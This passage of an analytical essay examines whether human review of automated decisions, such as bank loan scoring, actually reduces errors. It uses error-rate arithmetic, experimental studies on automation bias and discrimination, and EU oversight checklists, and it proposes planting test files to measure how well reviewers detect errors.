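If the software has an error rate of 5%, it makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. An analyst with a detection rate of 30% corrects 150 of them. If she wrongly changes 1% of the 9,500 correct decisions, she adds 95 mistakes, and the error rate falls to 4.45%. If she wrongly changes 2%, she adds 190, and the error rate rises to 5.4%. Her review reduces errors only if her false override rate is below about 1.6%.

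| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Errors added | Override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| Careful analyst | 150 | 95 | 2.45% | 4.45% |
| Hasty analyst | 150 | 190 | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Analyst who catches nothing | 0 | 245 | 2.45% | 7.45% |

A regulator who looked only at override rates could not tell the careful analyst from the one who catches nothing. Both change 245 decisions, but the careful analyst leaves 445 mistakes and the other leaves 745. The Dutch guidance on meaningful intervention recommends monitoring how often reviewers override the system. That can reveal a sudden change worth investigating, such as a fall to zero, but not whether the overrides were right.

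A high rate of agreement is just as ambiguous. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, gives the example of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed the software's recommendation in 95% of cases. If the software was wrong in 5% of cases, the officers' review was perfect if they changed exactly those assessments, but they doubled the error rate to 10% if they changed only correct ones. The 95% figure is a good reason to look more closely, but interpreting it requires knowing which assessments were right.

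In a yes-or-no decision, review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's changes are correct. This is harder to achieve when the software makes fewer errors. If the software gets 20% of decisions wrong and a reviewer corrects 30% of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors as long as she wrongly changes fewer than 7.5% of the correct decisions. If the software gets only 1% wrong and she still corrects 30% of the errors, that limit falls to about 0.3%, or three in every thousand correct decisions.

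Review can help much more when the software is poor. In the airline passenger case, reviewers had found that at least five out of six matches were false. An official who corrected only a fifth of the false matches could not increase the total number of errors, even if he also rejected every true match. The police would be unlikely to accept that exchange, because they consider missing a terrorist far worse than checking an innocent passenger.

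The formula counts all errors equally, so a wrongly refused mortgage has the same weight as a wrongly granted overdraft. The total also does not show whether most of the errors affect women. A bank can partly correct for this by weighting errors by their harm and calculating separate rates for each group.

Other legal goals do not fit the formula. Bygrave's objection that a machine should not make important decisions about people does not depend on the machine's accuracy. The error rate also does not measure whether a refused applicant received reasons she could understand, had a chance to answer them, or could hold anyone responsible. If a platform restores the teacher's post a month after the anniversary for which she wrote it, this counts as a corrected error in the formula, although most of the harm to her freedom of expression remains. A bank could have excellent detection and false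 override rates and still breach Article 22(3) of the GDPR by ignoring everyone who objects.

### What the experiments found

Ben Green's 2022 review, a standard reference for sceptics of human oversight, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Green argued that little evidence supported the documents' assumption that people could supervise algorithms, and he wanted institutions to produce such evidence before relying on human oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of his criticism but consider the evidence mixed, because people have caught errors in some settings.

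A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues supports a qualified version of Green's view. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate.

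That pattern fits the formula, since a reviewer who is less accurate than the software has few errors to correct and many correct answers they could wrongly change. But "the better of the two" is a demanding benchmark. A bank that now relies on its analysts alone would gain from giving them software, even if the software alone would do better still. Using AI advice to complete a task also differs somewhat from supervising a system in case it fails.

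#### Fair and discriminatory software

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran the experiment closest to the concerns of EU law. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate doing a job. They also received money from a lender and decided how much of the proceeds to return, to simulate repaying a loan.

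The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among other data, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. A "fair" version used neither characteristic. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals worked without software, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

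Participants followed the fair and generic versions of the software equally often, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic version might lead them to discriminate. Without software, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair version, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians.

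The professionals often went against the software. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following it. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, warns that human oversight "may even perpetuate" discrimination. The warning is fair, but the professionals seem to have reduced the bias without removing it. Because they so often ignored the generic software's preference for men, a bank that had let it decide alone would probably have discriminated more.

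Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair software to suit their own preferences. Their statistics support this only in part, since those preferences influenced choices about equally with and without software. Money may explain some of the results, because the generic version was more accurate than the fair one on the data used to build it (about 92% against 85%), which gave a professional paid by results a reason to follow it despite the warning. Real banks create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

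This work took place online, with small payments and short profiles of strangers, although the EDPS describes it as field experiments. A loan analyst has a fuller file, more at stake and a legal duty not to discriminate. The experiment is better evidence that a warning and an override option do not prevent discrimination than it is of how much discrimination occurs in real lending.

#### Officials, cadets and radiologists

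Experiments with public officials give a less alarming picture of automation bias. In *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021), later expanded, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions about schoolteachers' contracts. Participants received a prediction about a teacher, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and information that contradicted it. Across three studies, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants (civil servants in the largest), people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

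The second study found a different problem, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. People followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from software or a person. The civil servants did not show this tendency. The researchers suggest that they had become more careful after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm in wrongly accusing parents of childcare benefit fraud. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. The results also do not show that officials notice errors, because officials may trust an algorithm no more than an expert and still trust both too much.

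*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measures reliance on wrong advice more directly. Cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public performed an identification task with help from an AI system. On easy items where the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, trust in AI and practice-round performance. The cadets' result is encouraging, but it could reflect whom West Point admits as much as how it trains them. Loan files are also seldom as clear as the easy items. The analysis covers only wrong advice, so it provides no false override rate.

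The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. If a bank's analyst can confirm a refusal with one click but must write two paragraphs to grant the loan, she will probably catch fewer errors. She may also overturn fewer correct refusals, so the effect on the final error rate is uncertain.

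Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who had little reason to care about the answers to questions such as whether a stranger would reoffend. Evidence of the bias was much weaker where experts performed a task from their own job, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

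Expertise does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors. In a 2023 study cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. Both experienced radiologists and beginners were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

#### A hotline where review helped

Child protection offers one of the best examples of useful review. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Software gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

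A longer analysis found that the staff overrode the software appropriately in most of these cases, and were good at spotting reports whose risk the software had underestimated. The staff and the software together also produced smaller disparities between groups than the software would have alone. The staff could do this because they used information other than the score. An employee who sees only a score and a "confirm" button doesn't have that information.

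Staff can also ignore a score without finding any errors in it. Eiermann and Fitzpatrick report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match risk scores, partly because the tool lacked knowledge of the context. The caseworkers did not object to algorithms on principle. Their independence reduces errors only if they tend to be right when they disagree with the score.

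### What a reviewer needs

The hotline staff used the information they had, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment mostly did not act on the warning they received. Sterz and colleagues' framework helps explain such differences. They assume that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, as Article 14 of the AI Act also provides, and argue that a person can do this effectively only if she meets four conditions.

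- **Causal power:** She can change the result or stop the system. A stop button that does not work, or an employer who ignores her corrections, gives her only the appearance of power.
- **Epistemic access:** She knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** She can decide what to do and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
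- **Fitting intentions:** She wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the interests of the people affected.

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what she does as an overseer. This makes Elish's complaint about moral crumple zones more precise. An analyst whose screen hides the namesake's default lacks epistemic access, so she is not morally responsible for missing it.

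Two public programmes described by the EDPS show how an employer can undermine these conditions. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the software, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many sent the notices without proper review because management rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, which is fair if it isn't taken to mean that the staff were simply bad people.

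Incentives can also change how officials use a prediction when they keep full control over the decision. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed a field experiment from 2013 and 2014 in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. Software predicted how long each new jobseeker would stay unemployed, so that caseworkers could focus on those at risk of long unemployment. The 86 caseworkers saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of 3,183 jobseekers.

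The caseworkers did the opposite of what the canton wanted. They arranged earlier second meetings with people whom the software expected to find work quickly, and those people left unemployment sooner. Arni and Körtner suggest that the caseworkers feared blame, since a supervisor could now see when a jobseeker took longer than predicted. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The experiment did not test whether caseworkers caught errors, but it shows that software can redirect officials' work without taking any decision from them. A count of overrides would not reveal this effect.

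Accountability can help or hinder review. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who expects to justify her decisions may pay closer attention. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the software, she may approve a result she believes is wrong. They also mention role conflicts. A recruiter who must both choose the best candidates and prevent unfairness may neglect the second task when it means inviting someone who looks weaker on paper.

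The abilities listed in Article 14 cover causal power and epistemic access, but the Act has little equivalent of fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14(4) mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. This omission is serious for the refused applicant, because the namesake's default is an error in the input, and an analyst could interpret the score perfectly and still miss it.

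The conditions are less useful as a pass-or-fail test. Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness is a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough, so lawyers still have no clear rule. The condition of epistemic access also comes close to assuming success, because any missed error can be explained by saying that the analyst did not know enough about the situation. An inspector can find out beforehand whether she knows enough only by testing her.

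### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking whether a company complies with Article 14. One is a checklist, which an auditor might use to ask whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick and cheap, and a small company can prepare for it, but the bank with an unread manual and a one-hour course could satisfy every item.

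Researchers could instead observe overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. They could also compare different screens, training courses or working conditions. Such studies provide much better evidence, but they need people who know how to design experiments, and the results may not carry over from one field to another, such as from hiring to medicine. Nobody has settled how often a company should repeat them, for example after each software update or change of staff.

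Langer and colleagues propose starting with a checklist and adding an empirical study where the checklist gives no sufficiently clear result. This would save money, but a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong. The amount of harm at stake, or a run of successful complaints, might be a better reason to start testing. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. That should worry both sides of the legal debate, because careless companies could improvise while honest ones would be unsure what is required.

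In a 2025 paper, the EDPS argues that empirical evidence should guide the design of oversight and recommends regular external audits of both the software and the people using it. It also criticises several common assumptions, including the belief that explanations always help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, participants made significantly less accurate choices when they received wrong treatment recommendations with simple explanations.

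The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, but it recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default if their staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This resembles the data protection authorities' test for a solely automated decision. The paper also adopts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, but replaces self-control with "agency", the operator's ability to override the system when appropriate. Fatigue and attention appear elsewhere in the paper. Many of its examples are well-known failures, such as Robodebt and the Boeing 737 MAX, which show how oversight fails but provide little evidence of how often it works.

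In May 2026 the EDPS turned the paper into a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Some of its roughly forty items concern documents and job descriptions. Others require an institution to collect evidence, for example by measuring the error detection rate, testing staff without the software's help, recording and analysing every override, and sampling a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%. An institution could not honestly tick these boxes without doing some of the empirical work that Langer and colleagues describe.

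The EDPS checklist, however, sets no minimum error-detection rate. An institution whose reviewers catch 5% of errors can tick the same box for measuring the rate as one whose reviewers catch 80%. The checklist's example indicators cover error detection and override frequency but not the false override rate, which an institution could estimate by checking which overrides were right. The EDPS says the checklist is not a formal compliance test, so a company could not use a completed copy to prove that it had met Article 14.

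One checklist item is the "four eyes" principle, under which more than one person independently reviews decisions with serious effects. How much this helps depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. If two analysts both have the careful analyst's rates and make their mistakes independently, letting either of them change the software's decision lowers the error rate from 4.45% with one analyst to 4.34%. Requiring both to agree on the change raises it to 4.56%, because they would jointly correct only 9% of the errors. Real analysts probably miss many of the same difficult errors, so the gain may be even smaller in practice. The checklist sensibly asks for a documented way to resolve disagreements.

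The EDPS also insists that oversight cannot make up for a bad system, and that an institution should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. The formula supports this advice, since reducing the software's error rate from 5% to 4% would benefit the bank more than having the careful analyst review every decision.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure reviewers' detection rate is to plant errors in the files they review. The bank could add fictitious loan files to its analysts' normal queue. In some, the software has refused a good applicant because of a namesake's default or a misplaced comma in her salary. In others, it has approved someone who obviously cannot repay. The bank would also include files that the software judged correctly, because otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by overriding everything. The analysts would know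 that some files are tests but not which ones, and the bank would keep the results out of real applicants' records.

Airport security already uses this method. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts images of fictitious weapons and other threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable times, then immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. According to the EDPS, this helps to keep screeners attentive. The EDPS checklist recommends regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond, provided that the exercise does not harm anyone or interfere with the staff's work.

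An experiment can also test why reviewers miss errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient and whether the label attributed it to a person or to AI. The bank could use a similar design to test whether its analysts catch bad loans but overlook unfair refusals. It could also have half the analysts judge each file before seeing the score, and compare their detection rates with those of the other half.

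Small tests give imprecise estimates. Suppose the analysts correct 15 of 50 planted errors, a detection rate of 30%. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, runs from about 19% to 44%. If they also wrongly change 5 of 500 correct files, their false override rate is 1%, with an interval from about 0.4% to 2.3%. That interval includes the break-even point of 1.6%, so the bank still would not know whether review reduces errors. With 2,000 correct files and the same rate, the interval would narrow to between 0.6% and 1.5%, but reviewing them at ten minutes each would take the analysts more than 330 hours. The break-even point would also still be uncertain because it depends on the detection rate.

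The frequency of planted errors also affects the result. Attention declines when errors are rare, as the EDPS notes, so analysts who meet an error in every tenth file may stay more alert than they would in ordinary work. The bank can reduce this problem by spreading the test over several months, but will then wait longer for an answer. The test also covers only mistakes its designers thought of, such as a misplaced comma, and the errors that matter most may be ones that nobody at the bank has noticed.

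Discrimination is particularly hard to plant in a single file, because each refusal can look reasonable on its own. The bank could give different analysts pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's gender, then compare results across many pairs to see whether the analysts treat the two groups differently. This would not settle what counts as a fair result when the groups differ in income or employment history, a difficulty that also arises in Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example. The bank cannot calculate a detection rate for cases where experts cannot agree on the right answer.

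A bad result does not show who is to blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) divides failures into five groups, only one of which concerns the human reviewer. The others concern the machine, the workflow, the interface and outside pressures. If the analysts miss every namesake because their screens do not show dates of birth, more training will not help. A bank that punishes low detection rates may lead its analysts to override whenever they are in doubt, which would raise the false override rate.

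The bank can also ask independent experts to make a blind second decision on a random sample of real files, as a platform could for its removals. This would catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but if 5% of decisions were wrong, the bank would need about 1,000 files to find 50 mistakes. Because such checks can come too late and miss people outside the sample, the EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with closer scrutiny where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low.

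None of these tests covers how the bank treats someone who objects. To test that, a tester could pose as a refused applicant and write to the bank that the mortgage default belongs to another woman with the same name. The bank might correct the data, rerun the score and grant the loan without anyone reading the rest of her letter. Or it might refuse for a good reason and explain why the mistaken default made no difference. The tester would therefore have to read the bank's reply, as well as record the outcome, to judge whether the bank took her objection seriously.
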